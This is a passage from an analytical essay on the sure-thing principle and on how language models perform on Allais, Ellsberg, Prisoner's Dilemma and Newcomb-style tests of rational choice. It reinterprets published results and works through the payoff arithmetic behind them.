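2. Cross out any plan that depends on something the agent won't have observed by then.
3. Look for one remaining plan that the agent prefers to its actual choice given the event, and also given its absence.

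If such a plan exists, and following it wouldn't change the probability of the event, the agent violates the principle. Otherwise, its choice is consistent with the principle, even if it looks like a violation.

Suppose the wrong room yields 7 instead of −20. Entering and going left now yields 10 or 7, which is more than the 6 for staying out wherever the prize is. An agent that enters when it knows where the prize is, but stays out when it doesn't, now actually breaks the principle. Its recorded choices are the same as before, so nobody could tell the two cases apart without knowing the payoff for guessing wrong.

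Neither accepting the second gamble in Tversky and Shafir's experiment nor competing in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma involves a later choice, so an agent that prefers the option in both known cases but rejects it in the unknown one can't justify this by its partial information. Neither can the student who pays $5 for a useless exam result, because the student could have bought the trip at once, which was better whatever the grade.

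Testing P2 requires the same care in deciding what counts as a common consequence. Two first moves may earn the same immediate reward if E doesn't happen but leave the agent with different options afterward. They have a common consequence outside E only if everything that follows is also the same. An experimenter who compares only single-step rewards may therefore report a violation when the agent faced two different problems.

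## Allais and Ellsberg tests on language models

In the Allais and Ellsberg problems, an agent chooses once, learns nothing more before the draw and has no later move to plan for. Partial information therefore can't justify a pair of preferences that conflicts with P2, so the conflict is a real violation. Researchers have tested language models on both problems since 2023. The models have mostly become better at gambles with stated probabilities, but they still tend to avoid the urn with unknown contents.

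### The Allais problems, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o

In 2023, *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, on the Allais paradox. The model violated independence, but in the opposite direction to people. In Allais's original version, the reverse of the human pattern is to choose B (a chance of $5 million) over A (a certain $1 million), and then C (an 11 percent chance of $1 million) over D (a 10 percent chance of $5 million). No simple rule of thumb produces this pattern. An agent that wants the highest average prize chooses B and D, and one that wants the best chance of winning something chooses A and C.

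People sometimes show the reverse pattern too. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, chose some of their gambles because they expected people to show it. In one set, people choose between a sure sum and an even chance of a larger one, and then between the same prizes with both chances halved. Judging whether a model errs in the human direction therefore requires knowing what people choose when given the same prizes and probabilities. The GPT-3.5 result still counts against simple copying, because Allais's pair of gambles is among the most written about, and the model showed the opposite of the usual human pattern.

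*Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*, a 2024 Cognitive Science Society paper, tested GPT-4 on two forms of the Allais problem, one that changes a common consequence and one that scales down both chances of winning. GPT-4 did not show the Allais paradox in either form. It failed on Ellsberg's problem, but passed once the prompt included some high-level principles of rational choice.

That last result seems to conflict with Bini and colleagues' finding that a warning about human errors made models less rational. The prompts may explain the difference, because an account of human errors gives a model examples to imitate as well as a principle to apply. GPT-4 was also easier to persuade than Slovic and Tversky's students, most of whom stuck with their violations, though the students had read arguments for both sides.

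A later audit by Puutio and Do had less favorable results. They collected 1,600 completions from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek and a model they call GPT-Mini, using four tests of rationality. On the test with Allais-type lotteries, the models violated independence in 36 percent of cases on average. Puutio and Do consider this close to human laboratory results and attribute it to next-word prediction.

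The 36 percent figure is hard to interpret without the direction of the violations. An agent that answered at random would violate independence half the time. An agent that always preferred B and D, but chose the other option by mistake in 24 percent of runs for each choice, would produce a mismatched pair in 36 percent of cases (2 × 0.76 × 0.24). Half of those pairs would show the Allais pattern and half its reverse. A strong human-like bias could produce the same total with nearly all the violations in one direction. The audit also can't isolate next-word prediction as the cause, because all these models went through later training.

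### What "Sparks of Rationality" tested

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms on open models: two small versions of Qwen3, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and the reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of Olmo 3. Each model could answer A, B or "Indifferent".

| Axiom | Task | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Choose between two options, shown in both orders | Refusing to compare them, or changing the choice with the order |
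| Transitivity | Choose in every pairing of three options | Preferring x to y, y to z and z to x |
| Continuity | Choose between $20 and a chance of $30 (otherwise $10), as the chance rises from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5 | Switching back and forth |
| Independence | Choose between two gambles, then again after mixing both with the same third gamble | Reversing the choice |

Models complied with the axioms more often when they reasoned in writing before answering. Without written reasoning, they often failed even basic requirements, and Tak and colleagues concluded that it makes little sense to use such models in economic settings.

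However, the independence test is weak evidence about the Allais pattern. In one of its questions, option A pays $30 with a probability of 67 percent and option B pays $20 with the same probability, and both pay $10 otherwise. On 100 tickets, A pays $10 more on 67 and the same on the other 33, so anyone who prefers more money takes A, including people who give the Allais answers and agents that follow Buchak's rule. The prompt also told the model to maximise its monetary gain, and a model following that instruction would take B and D in the Allais problems, whatever it would have chosen otherwise. A model that fails this test can't reliably compare two gambles, which is a more basic fault than putting too much weight on certainty.

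Tak and colleagues had a good reason for the instruction. Their independence test needs a clear preference to start from, and without a stated goal a model may get stuck on whether it has preferences. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between receiving $20 and $30, it wrote that it was an AI and couldn't receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the $30.

A separate set of questions gives better evidence because its prompts didn't tell the models what to maximise. The models chose between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble whose average payoff was 5 to 15 percent higher or lower. Without reasoning, models often took the gamble at much the same rate whether its average payoff was higher or lower than the sure sum. With reasoning, their choices switched sharply where the two were equal.

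From choices like these, Tak and colleagues also estimated how much weight a model gives to a stated probability p, using the formula

w(p) = exp[−β × (−ln p)^α]

If α and β are both 1, then w(p) = p and the model uses the probability as stated. An agent that does this satisfies independence whatever its utility for money. For the small Qwen3 model with reasoning on, the fitted curve was close to w(p) = p, and its utility for money was close to linear. Such an agent should take B and D in the Allais problems.

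But the gambles in this set used probabilities between 30 and 70 percent. The Allais problems depend on how an agent treats a step from 99 to 100 percent compared with one from 10 to 11 percent, and a curve fitted in the middle of the range is weak evidence about either end. A model could weight probabilities almost linearly from 30 to 70 percent and still give extra weight to certainty.

Tak and colleagues could also change how a model weights probabilities through the prompt. When told to act as a frightened person, Qwen3 gave even high probabilities a low weight and almost never gambled. Suppose, for illustration, that a frightened model weights a probability p as p³, values money in proportion to its amount, and combines the two by Buchak's rule. Option B is then worth 0.99³ × 1 + 0.10³ × 4, or about $0.97 million, so the model takes the certain million. In the second problem, C is worth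 about $1,300 and D $5,000, so it takes D. Together these choices form the Allais pattern. A developer who tested the model only without the fear prompt would miss it.

### Why one bet on an urn can't break P2

Tak and colleagues asked language models to choose between a known urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an unknown urn with 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Drawing a red ball won the same prize from either urn. Across variations in the prize, the wording and the order of the options, most models chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people do. The instruction-tuned Olmo 3 seemed neutral, but its choices mostly followed the order of the options.

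The program always picked the model's most likely next word, which probably exaggerates the gap between models and people. A near-perfect score shows that the leaning appears across prompts and prizes, but not that it is strong.

These choices also don't violate P2. To see why, imagine drawing one ball from each urn, which gives four possible states:

| Bet | Both red | Known red, unknown black | Known black, unknown red | Both black |
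|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known urn, red wins | $30 | $30 | nothing | nothing |
| Unknown urn, red wins | $30 | nothing | $30 | nothing |
| Known urn, black wins | nothing | nothing | $30 | $30 |
| Unknown urn, black wins | nothing | $30 | nothing | $30 |

The first two bets pay the same when both balls are red and when both are black, so only the middle columns matter. Someone who prefers the known urn for red would rather win in the second column than in the third. The last two bets also agree in the outer columns, but there the unknown urn pays in the second column. P2 therefore requires anyone who prefers the known urn for red to prefer the unknown urn for black. The choice between the two red bets can't reveal a violation by itself, because the person may think the unknown urn holds fewer red balls.

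That belief may be sensible, because somebody filled the urn, and a person who bets against a better-informed opponent should expect bad odds. *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* reports an experiment that removed this worry by ensuring that nobody else knew the odds either, and the human participants then preferred the ambiguous bet. Suspicion can't explain every case of avoiding an unknown urn, since many people also avoided the one in Jabarian and Lazarus's two-ball bet, where no mix of colours could have made it the worse choice. But a model told only that the ratio is "unspecified" can't rule out an unfavourable urn.

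Bini and colleagues offered bets on both colours, and their four large models chose the known urn for each, so a belief about the mix of colours in the unknown urn can't explain the choices. *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines* reports that GPT-4 failed Ellsberg's problem, which in its standard form also includes both bets.

Helzner also used urns, but the design wasn't meant to detect ambiguity aversion. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose among two to four gambles at a time from a pool of 30 with three levels of ambiguity, and each made 300 choices at each of five temperatures. Helzner's statistical model allows almost any beliefs about the 30 gambles, so if a language model avoided the ambiguous ones, the analysis could attribute this to a low estimate of their chances of winning. The same alternative explanation applies to a single bet on red.

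Even with the reversed bet, an agent may take the known urn twice out of indifference. An experimenter can rule this out by paying slightly more on the unknown urn. Suppose it pays $31 and the known urn pays $30. Write q for the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn and set the utility of nothing at zero. An agent that maximises expected utility and still takes the known urn for red must have

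0.5 × u(30) ≥ q × u(31)

and since $31 is worth more than $30, q must be below one half. If it also takes the known urn for black, 1 − q must be below one half as well, which is impossible. This works for any utility function that rises with money.

Raising the prize on the unknown urn further would measure how strong the aversion is. An agent that only breaks ties in favour of the known urn switches as soon as the unknown one pays more. An agent that follows the worst-case rule might instead think the chance of each colour lies between 40 and 60 percent. If it values money in proportion to its amount, it switches only when the prize passes $37.50, because 0.4 × $37.50 equals the $15 that the known urn is worth. If it thinks the unknown urn might contain no winning balls, it never switches. Neither Bini and colleagues nor Tak and colleagues varied the prize on one urn alone, so their results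 can't distinguish a tie-breaking habit from extreme caution.

### Which models have taken the tests

The direct tests mostly used models that are now old:

| Study | Models | Allais-type choices | Ellsberg-type choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* | GPT-3.5 | violated, in reverse | not tested |
| *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines* | GPT-4 | no violation | failed, then passed with principles |
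| Bini and colleagues | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B | not tested | known urn for both colours |
| Puutio and Do | GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, GPT-Mini, DeepSeek | 36 percent violations | not tested |
| Tak and colleagues | Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 | independence only, with instructions to maximise money | known urn, red only |

There seems to be no published Allais or Ellsberg test of the GPT-5 series, Claude Opus 4.5 or later, Gemini 3, or the newer models that led the field by December 2026. Recent studies of risk have often used other problems. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, for instance, uses the St. Petersburg game instead of either paradox because the game requires a model to name a price, which makes models easier to compare.

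Experiments on simpler gambles give some idea of how newer models might answer. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and the small GPT-5 nano chose a gamble over a sure sum in at least 94 percent of trials when the gamble's average payoff was higher, and in at most 10 percent when it was lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the average payoff somewhat less closely, at 84 and 11 percent. If these models treated the Allais problems the same way, nearly all their answers would be B and D.

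Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found a similar split among 20 models. Reasoning models came close to maximising the expected payoff, and their choices changed little with the order of the options or the framing of outcomes as gains or losses. Conversational models were less rational, slightly more like people, and sensitive to both order and framing.

But consistency in choices may not carry over to prices. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes an experiment with 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A typical question was which of two sales leads a business should call first, one with an 80 percent chance of a $300 job or one with a 20 percent chance of a $1,400 job. The models tended to choose the safer lead but, in a separate session, put a higher price on the riskier one. Psychologists have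 known about the same reversal in people since the 1970s. An agent that applied a single utility function to both questions wouldn't show this reversal, but the experiment doesn't test independence because neither question changes a common consequence.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that the open and frontier models it tested did worst on the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which requires that adding a third option not change the preference between the first two. Despite the similar name, this is a different requirement from the independence axiom. Levi's theory of rational choice allows agents to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but these models probably did so for a more mundane reason, since the worst violations came from models that heavily favoured an option for its label or position.

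Ellis and Huang showed Allais-type gambles to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, but asked them to predict what particular people would choose rather than to make their own choices. The 267 participants each made 13 choices, wrote instructions for an AI agent, and then made 13 new choices. In the first set, three quarters of them showed the common-ratio or common-consequence effect, or the reverse of one, at least once. Claude correctly predicted 74 percent of the new choices when it saw a person's earlier choices, 71 percent when it saw their written instructions, and 65 percent when it had no information about the person. Each additional effect that a person had shown lowered Claude's accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points when it saw the earlier choices and 4.1 points when it saw the instructions.

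An agent acting for someone with Allais-type preferences should therefore probably look at the person's past decisions as well as their instructions. The experiment can't conclusively show how Claude would choose for itself. When Claude predicted from past choices, it agreed with a standard expected-utility model 80 percent of the time, but that model was as accurate as Claude, so the data may have contained little else to predict from.

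### Why risk and ambiguity come apart

When a prompt states every probability, a model can multiply, add and compare. Developers train reasoning models heavily on problems of this kind. Paired comparisons of open models in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* suggest that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the more rational group and the rest. If the prompt leaves the probabilities out, the model must make an assumption about the urn before it can calculate, such as treating both colours as equally likely, and there is no answer that a grader could check. GPT-4's improvement on Ellsberg's problem after reading normative principles fits this explanation, since a principle could supply the missing step.

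Researchers could easily mistake another difference between the tests for a difference between risk and ambiguity. In the Allais problems, B's average prize is $390,000 more than A's, and D's is $390,000 more than C's. In the usual urn problems, an agent that treats the colours symmetrically finds that both bets are worth the same. Even a model that calculates perfectly then has to choose on other grounds, and an obvious one is to take the bet it knows more about. Most models in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* likewise preferred the sure sum when the gamble had the same average value, although the prompt stated every probability.

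Kenneth Payne's *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* shows how much the story around a choice can matter when the options have the same average payoff. Five models chose among three such options, with all probabilities stated. In a story about a championship game, they took the safest option 89 percent of the time when the scores were level and the riskiest 86 percent of the time when their team was behind. In a story about changing careers, the pattern reversed, and they were more cautious when they faced a loss. The effects were about the same size whether or not a model had calculated the averages, which is unsurprising because the averages were equal. They vanished when Payne gave two of the models only the mathematics.

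Stated probabilities encourage models to calculate, but calculation settles a choice only when one option has the higher expected value. To test whether models avoid ambiguity for its own sake, an experimenter should make the unknown urn the better bet. Jabarian and Lazarus's two-ball bet does this without changing the prizes. If every mix of 100 balls is equally likely, the chance of drawing two balls of the same colour is 67 percent from the unknown urn and 50 percent from the known one. A reasoning model that still chose the known urn would be accepting a much lower chance of winning to avoid ambiguity, and suspicion about the unknown urn's contents wouldn't justify the choice.

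### How the results fit the three views

Results on the Allais problems fit poorly with the view that models copy human inconsistencies. GPT-3.5 reversed the human pattern, GPT-4 showed no violation, and later reasoning models choose between simple gambles much more like calculators than like people. Models also seem to expect people to choose this way, which would make human inconsistencies harder to copy. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o, Llama 3 and other models with a large set of human decisions. When the models simulated or predicted those decisions, their answers were closer to expected value than people's were.

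The idea that models copy human choices explains the Ellsberg urn results better than the Allais results, because on the urns models lean the same way as people. But the large models in Bini and colleagues' study and most of those in Tak and colleagues' leaned that way almost without exception, and a simple preference for known quantities when the options are otherwise tied would also produce this pattern.

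The view that reward training removes inconsistencies fits the Allais evidence best, although part of the improvement comes from reasoning at the time of the choice. Tak and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 model, so training alone can't explain the difference between the two settings. The view can also accommodate ambiguity aversion. When both urns have the same expected return, an agent loses no expected return by always taking the known one, so training for reward doesn't discourage the habit. If the unknown urn paid more and the colours were equally likely, the habit would reduce expected reward, and a well-trained model should drop it.

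Some results seem specific to language models. Besides the GPT-3.5 reversal, Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B asked an average of $5.17 to sell small household objects but offered $7.89 to buy them, whereas people usually ask more to sell an object than they would pay for it. Rewording the sale as the resale of a gift didn't close the gap. The models may have learned to quote fair or generous prices, and this habit could affect their choices between gambles in ways that neither human psychology nor expected utility would predict.

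## Tests on language models with a known and an unknown state

In a test of the everyday form of the principle, unlike in the Allais and Ellsberg problems, a model chooses three times: once knowing that an event happened, once knowing that it didn't, and once not knowing. There is little direct evidence from such tests. Two benchmarks for language models include Shafir and Tversky's Prisoner's Dilemma tasks, but neither includes the two-stage gamble or the Hawaii trip.

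### HumanStudy-Bench

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, rebuilt 12 published experiments as text and had 10 models answer as simulated participants. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek V3.2. One of the 12 experiments is Shafir and Tversky's, which has three tasks:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** The player chooses in the usual three versions of the one-shot game.
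- **Paying for information.** The player can pay a small fee to learn the other's move before choosing.
- **Newcomb's problem.** Box A holds 20 points. Box B holds 250 points if a computer program has predicted that the player will take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. The player takes either Box B or both boxes.

*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same benchmark, reports how often the models reproduced human effects. Where people had shown an effect, 50 percent of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. When the direction was right, 54 percent of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the human size. Telling a model to act as a human participant noticeably improved agreement with people on 15 of the 45 hypotheses tested and worsened it on another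 15.

The 50 percent figure covers all 12 experiments, so it isn't an estimate of how often models show the disjunction effect. The leaderboards in both papers also pool the Prisoner's Dilemma study with three other studies of strategic games, which cover number guessing, bargaining and trust. In the first paper, agreement with the human results, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.343 on these four studies and 0.464 on the social psychology studies. A low score would also be hard to interpret, because a model that competes in all three versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma obeys the sure-thing principle but fails to reproduce the human effect.

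Recognizing a famous experiment didn't make models behave like its participants. Liu and colleagues asked two models to identify the sources of a trust game and a vignette about blame for side effects. DeepSeek V3.2 named the trust game's source in 95 percent of runs and GPT-OSS 120b in 65 percent, yet both reproduced the human results poorly. DeepSeek named the vignette's source in every run and GPT-OSS in only 5 percent, and both matched people almost perfectly. The researchers didn't run this check on the Prisoner's Dilemma, but their results count against the idea that a model will copy a human inconsistency just because its training data described it.

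### Recovering choice rates from the Tokyo scores

A University of Tokyo study, *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*, reports separate scores for the three tasks. It tested four models with several kinds of prompt. The plainest gave no description of the participant, while others added the participant's age, gender and education, or a short life story. In the study's own method, SPIN, the model turns a profile into personality scores, describes how that person would feel about the task, and then chooses based on those feelings.

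Averaged over the three tasks, the scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.64 with no description and were about 0.83 with SPIN. These scores measure distance from the human results, so a higher score doesn't mean a more rational model. For paying and for Newcomb's problem, the formula is

score = 1 − |model's rate − human rate|

In the original experiments, people paid for the information 81 percent of the time, and 65 percent of them took only Box B. We can use these figures to calculate the models' rates from their scores. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.302 on paying with no description, so its rate was 69.8 percentage points from 81 percent. Since a rate can't exceed 100 percent, it must have paid about 11 percent of the time. Higher scores often leave two possible rates, one above the human rate and one below it.

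| Model | Pays, no description | Pays, SPIN | Only Box B, no description | Only Box B, SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11% | 67% or 95% | 38% or 93% | 58% or 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4% | 76% or 86% | 30% or 100% | 30% or 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9% | 55% | 30% or 100% | 63% or 68% |
| Qwen 3.5-max | 45% | 63% or 99% | 28% | 55% or 75% |

Gemini's score on Newcomb's problem was exactly 0.650 with all six kinds of prompt. It probably took only Box B every time, since a rate of 30 percent would be unlikely to stay the same across such different prompts.

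Three of the four models rarely paid for information unless the prompt described a participant. Not paying makes sense for a player who will compete whatever the other player does, because the information can't change the choice. In one of the study's printed examples, a simulated participant buys the information and then competes, which wastes the fee if the participant would have competed anyway.

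The Prisoner's Dilemma score is an average of six parts, so we can't generally recover the rates from it. We can, however, calculate what a particular pattern of behaviour would score. A model that always competes would do as follows:

| Part of the score | People | Always competes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, other's move unknown | 37% | 0% | 0.63 |
| Cooperation with a known cooperator | 16% | 0% | 0.84 |
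| Cooperation with a known competitor | 3% | 0% | 0.97 |
| Gap between unknown and known competitor | 34 points | 0 | 0.83 |
| Gap between unknown and known cooperator | 21 points | 0 | 0.895 |
| Order of the three rates | unknown highest, competitor lowest | all tied | 0 |

(The two gaps count at half weight, because a difference between two rates can range from −100 to 100 points.) The average is 0.694. With no description, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini both scored exactly that:

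| Model | No description | Age, gender and education | Life story | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.694 | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.698 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 0.642 | 0.635 | 0.913 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.813 | 0.754 | 0.639 | 0.779 |
| Qwen 3.5-max | 0.644 | 0.493 | 0.600 | 0.768 |

So these two models almost certainly competed every time, which is consistent with the sure-thing principle. Describing a participant usually moved the scores further from the human results, and for GPT-5.4-mini even SPIN scored only 0.004 higher than a model that always competed would.

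Only one of the 24 scores, Gemini's 0.913 with SPIN, is high enough to show that the simulated participants cooperated most when they didn't know the other player's move, as people do. By the study's formula, a group that cooperates with known cooperators at least as often as it does when the other player's move is unknown can score at most 0.892.

The SPIN results don't establish that Gemini already had a human habit, because the prompt may create the pattern. Its second step tells the model to assess trust, the risk of exploitation and the possible gains from cooperation, and to list reasons for and against cooperating. On the other hand, in the study's printed example the model gives its final answers to all three versions together, whereas Shafir and Tversky's participants met the versions scattered among 40 games. Seeing the versions side by side should make an inconsistency easier to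 avoid.

### Players who match a known move

Simulated participant 10, the printed example, cooperates when the other player's move is unknown, competes when that move is known to be competing, and cooperates when it is known to be cooperating. These choices don't violate the sure-thing principle, because it applies only to someone who would make the same choice in both known cases.

Only two of the eight possible sets of three answers break the principle. In one, the model competes in both known cases but cooperates in the unknown one. In the other, it cooperates in both known cases but competes in the unknown one. An experimenter has to look for those two sets in individual answers.

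A player who matches known moves can also have an ordinary reason for either choice when the other player's move is unknown. In the study's version of the game, each player gets 75 points if both cooperate and 30 if both compete. If only one competes, that player gets 85 and the other gets 25. Suppose a player values mutual cooperation as if it were worth 20 extra points. The player then cooperates with a known cooperator (95 against 85) and competes with a known competitor (30 against 25). If the player thinks the other will cooperate with probability q, cooperating is worth 25 + 70q and competing is worth 30 + 55q, so the player should cooperate when q is more than one third. Two players with these same values will therefore choose differently if their estimates of q fall on opposite sides of one third, and neither is being inconsistent.

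This player also has reason to pay to learn the other's move. If q is one half, the expected value without that information is 60 points for cooperating and 57.5 for competing. Knowing the move raises the expected value to 62.5, so paying up to 2.5 points for it is reasonable. Paying is evidence of muddled thinking only if the same player would compete in both known cases.

Players like this may be common in the simulations. According to the Tokyo study, simulated participants cooperated with known cooperators at a very high rate when the model skipped the step about feelings, and with the full method they still did so more often than people did. This affects how to interpret Gemini's result. Suppose that 34 percent of a group cooperate only with known cooperators, another 3 percent cooperate only with known competitors, and all of these people cooperate when the other's move is unknown.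 The rest always compete. The group then cooperates 37 percent of the time in the unknown case, 34 percent with a cooperator and 3 percent with a competitor. Nobody in the group violates the principle, but the group would score 0.955, higher than any model in the study.

Gemini's participants may therefore have reproduced the order of the human rates without any of them reasoning inconsistently. Some of Shafir and Tversky's players must have broken the principle, but the published score doesn't show whether any of Gemini's did. The individual answers would show this, and anyone repeating the study could count the sets of answers that break the principle.

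### When a choice is evidence about the other player

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against another AI agent. With no further information, every model except the older GPT-4o competed essentially every time. This result agrees with the Tokyo scores for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which were tested in both studies.

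Kundu and colleagues then told the models how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, and sampled each decision ten times. Six models always competed at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 percent similarity. GPT-5.4-mini competed at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of runs at 80 percent similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher levels. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout.

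Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the written reasoning. They found that the player's own payoff was an important consideration throughout, while the total payoff to both players rarely came up, so generosity was not the main reason the models cooperated. When the players were highly similar, up to 96 percent of the reasoning included some version of the idea that a similar player will reach the same conclusion.

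A calculation with the Tokyo study's payoffs shows how this argument works. Suppose a model takes "80 percent similar" to mean that the other player has an 80 percent chance of making the same choice. Then

- cooperating is worth 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 25 = 65 points
- competing is worth 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 85 = 41 points.

On this reading, cooperating is better whenever similarity is above 57 percent. But the models usually calculated as if a player who didn't make the same choice would compete. Competing is then worth 30 at any similarity, so cooperating is better above 10 percent. The similarity figure in the prompt is too vague to settle which calculation is right.

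Neither calculation changes which choice is best once the other player's move is fixed. Competing still earns 10 points more than cooperating against a cooperator, and 5 more against a competitor. If a model would compete in both known cases but cooperates with a similar player whose move is unknown, its choices have the form of a violation. Whether they are one depends on a long-standing dispute about the principle's first condition, that the act must not affect the probability of the event.

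Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it causes. The model's choice doesn't cause the other player's, so the independence condition is met, the sure-thing principle applies, and cooperating violates it. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by the outcomes to expect given that it is performed. Choosing to cooperate is evidence that a similar player has cooperated too, so the condition fails and the principle doesn't apply. Pearl's version of the condition supports the first conclusion, and Jeffrey's restriction of the principle to states that are independent of acts supports the second.

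The dispute matters more in practice for AI agents than for people, because two agents may run on the same model, and one agent's choice can then be very good evidence about the other's. Causal decision theorists would reply that having evidence about the other agent's choice still isn't the same as influencing it. That reply is harder to accept if both agents are running the same program on the same input, because it is then unclear whether they are making two separate decisions.

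This defence doesn't cover all of the cooperation. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated in some runs even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores based on random noise. Several models cooperated less when the prompt described the same information as a measure of difference. An agent that applied evidential decision theory carefully would consider what the score measured and whether it predicted the other player's choice in this game.

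Newcomb's problem raises the same question. The program has already made its prediction, so taking both boxes yields 20 more points than taking only Box B, whatever Box B contains. A simulated participant in the Tokyo study cites the program's record, in which players who took only Box B found 250 points in it 92 percent of the time, and players who took both boxes found them 17 percent of the time. At those rates, taking only Box B is worth 230 points on average and taking both is worth 62.5. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking only Box B, while causal decision theory recommends taking both. If Gemini did take only Box B every time, it chose as an evidential decision theorist would, and only a causal decision theorist should count that as violating the sure-thing principle.

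Such choices may become more common. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory, as earlier research had also found. If the trend holds, a test that assumes the causal view will record more violations as models improve, even if their reasoning is getting more careful. To avoid this, an experimenter can use an event that the model's choice gives no information about, such as a coin toss. The two-stage gamble works well because accepting the second gamble gives no evidence about the outcome of the first.

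### Inconsistent beliefs

A model can also give inconsistent answers in the known and unknown cases because its probability judgments contradict each other. One such error, which psychologists call the disjunction fallacy, is judging "A or B" less likely than A alone. This is different from the disjunction effect, which is a pattern of choices.

Models make errors of this general type, as the tests of GPT-4's probability estimates and of newer models' forecasts showed. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 30 percent and the chance of rain during the weekend at 25 percent. If it can bet on either for the same prize, it will choose the Saturday bet, even though the weekend bet pays whenever the Saturday bet does. That choice is inconsistent when the bets are written out as acts. But the model may want money in the ordinary way, and correcting the 25 percent estimate would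 correct the choice.

Some errors appear only when an experimenter compares answers to separate prompts. Suppose that a ticket costs $50 and pays $100 if a delivery is late. The model estimates the chance of a late delivery at 70 percent when told that supplier A is handling it, 60 percent when told that it is supplier B, and 40 percent when not told which. If the model considers only these two suppliers, the last estimate should be between 60 and 70 percent. A model that maximises its expected winnings using these estimates will buy the ticket in both known cases and decline it in the unknown one. An experimenter who recorded only the purchases would see a disjunction effect.

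These choices don't violate P2, which concerns the preferences an agent has at one time, before it learns anything. In the unknown prompt, the model treats a late delivery as 40 percent likely, and all its choices there can fit a single set of probabilities. But when the model learns the supplier's name, its estimate changes in a way that the rules of probability don't allow. The model therefore fails the usual test of the everyday principle without having the inconsistent preferences that the test is meant to detect.

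An experimenter can separate the two problems with refundable tickets. In the unknown prompt, the experimenter offers the model one ticket with a full refund if the supplier turns out to be B, and another with a full refund if it turns out to be A. The model's choices reveal its conditional preferences in Savage's sense, without the prompt telling it anything new. If the model puts the overall chance at 40 percent, the chance for at least one supplier must be 40 percent or less, so it should decline at least one of the refundable tickets. If it would buy both but still declines the ordinary ticket, its preferences are inconsistent. If it declines one, the problem is how its estimates change from prompt to prompt.

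The remedies differ too. When the error is in the estimates, a developer can have the model estimate the chance for each supplier, average the two figures, weighted by how likely each supplier is, and use the result in place of the model's direct estimate. If the suppliers are equally likely, the result is 65 percent, and the model buys the ticket in all three cases. This would not help a model that already accepts the 65 percent and still declines the ticket.

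## What a language model's answers in these tests measure

The sure-thing principle applies to a single agent with one set of beliefs and values. An experimenter who asks a person two questions can usually assume that the same person answers both, wants the prizes and hasn't read about the experiment. None of these assumptions is safe with a language model. If any of them is false, two answers that seem to violate the principle may not reflect any agent's preferences.

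### Famous problems in the training text

Models' training text describes the classic experiments in detail, including the results. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested five psychological effects with and without the experiment's name in the prompt, and then on new content. One effect appeared only when the prompt named it, and another appeared either way. A third needed the name but then grew stronger on new content, a fourth never appeared, and the fifth depended on whether the model would do the task at all. The result of a check on one famous problem therefore may not hold for another.

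A stricter check changes the payoffs so that the famous answer becomes a bad choice. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) runs each game in its original form, with a new story, with a new story and new numbers, and with payoffs under which the well-known result loses money. It also tests, in a separate session, whether the model can name the game. For the Allais problems, an experimenter could replace option B's losing ticket with a $2 million prize. B would then pay at least as much as A on every ticket, so a model that still chose A's certain $1 million would be following the famous answer, or a habit of taking sure things, instead of comparing the payoffs.

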